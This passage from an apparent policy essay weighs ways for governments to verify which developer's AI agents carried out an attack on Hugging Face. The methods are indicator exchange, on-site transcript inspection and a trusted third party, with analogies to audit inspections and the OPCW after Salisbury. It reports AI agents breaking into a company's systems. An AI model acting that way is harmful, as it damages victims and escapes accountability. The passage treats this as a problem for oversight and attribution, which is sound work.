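| Exchange indicators only | Whose agents they were, possibly within a day | Whether anyone ordered the attack | The developer can deny a match |
| Inspect records at the developer's premises | What the agents were told, what they did, and perhaps whether they would do it again | Orders given outside the records | The host controls access |
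| Use a trusted third party | Whether the transcripts and the victim's logs agree | Orders given outside the records | Both governments have to accept it |

#### Indicators only

Hugging Face could have sent the developer hashed credentials, account names and exact times to search for, and the developer would have reported only whether it found them. Cryptographic matching would have kept non-matching entries private. No transcript or customer's name would have left China, so officials there would have had less reason to object.

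In the reversed case, ModelScope could have sent OpenAI the same kinds of information. Either developer could have lied, but a denial would have been risky for the Hangzhou company because Hugging Face already had the name of its server and the FBI might soon have had more. If the agents had left no such name behind, a developer could have denied a match with little risk, and the exchange would have been much less useful.

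#### Inspection on the premises

American investigators could have read the transcripts in Hangzhou and taken away only notes that both sides had approved. If the developer had kept the model running, they could also have replayed the attack. But even METR, which was on good terms with OpenAI, got only part of the access it wanted. A foreign team would probably get less, and its members would be at personal risk under China's broad anti-espionage law.

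Financial regulators have solved a similar problem. For more than a decade, China prevented US inspectors from examining the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020, Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and American inspectors spent about two months in Hong Kong examining complete audit files. This suggests that China will allow inspections if the consequences of refusing are serious enough, but governments would not have two years to negotiate during a crisis over an AI attack. If the roles were reversed, Chinese inspectors would need access to OpenAI, which the US government would find difficult to accept after accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

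#### A trusted third party

A body that both governments trusted could have taken the developer's transcripts and Hugging Face's logs, compared them, and published only its conclusions. It could have shown that the records matched without giving either side the other's secrets. It would need staff from both countries or from neither. Both governments would have to agree on it before an incident, because after an accusation each would probably reject any body the other proposed.

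Such a body can establish what was used in an attack without settling who was responsible. After somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the UK asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to test the substance. The organisation's laboratories confirmed within about six weeks of the attack that the UK had correctly identified the nerve agent, but it did not say who had made or used it, and Russia continued to deny responsibility. A similar body for AI could have confirmed that the Hangzhou developer's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the argument over whether Beijing had ordered the break-in might still have continued.

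The governments could combine these methods. On the first day, the victim's government would send indicators through the incident channel and ask the developer to preserve its records and deposit a hash of them with an outside party. The two sides could then negotiate over who may read the transcripts.
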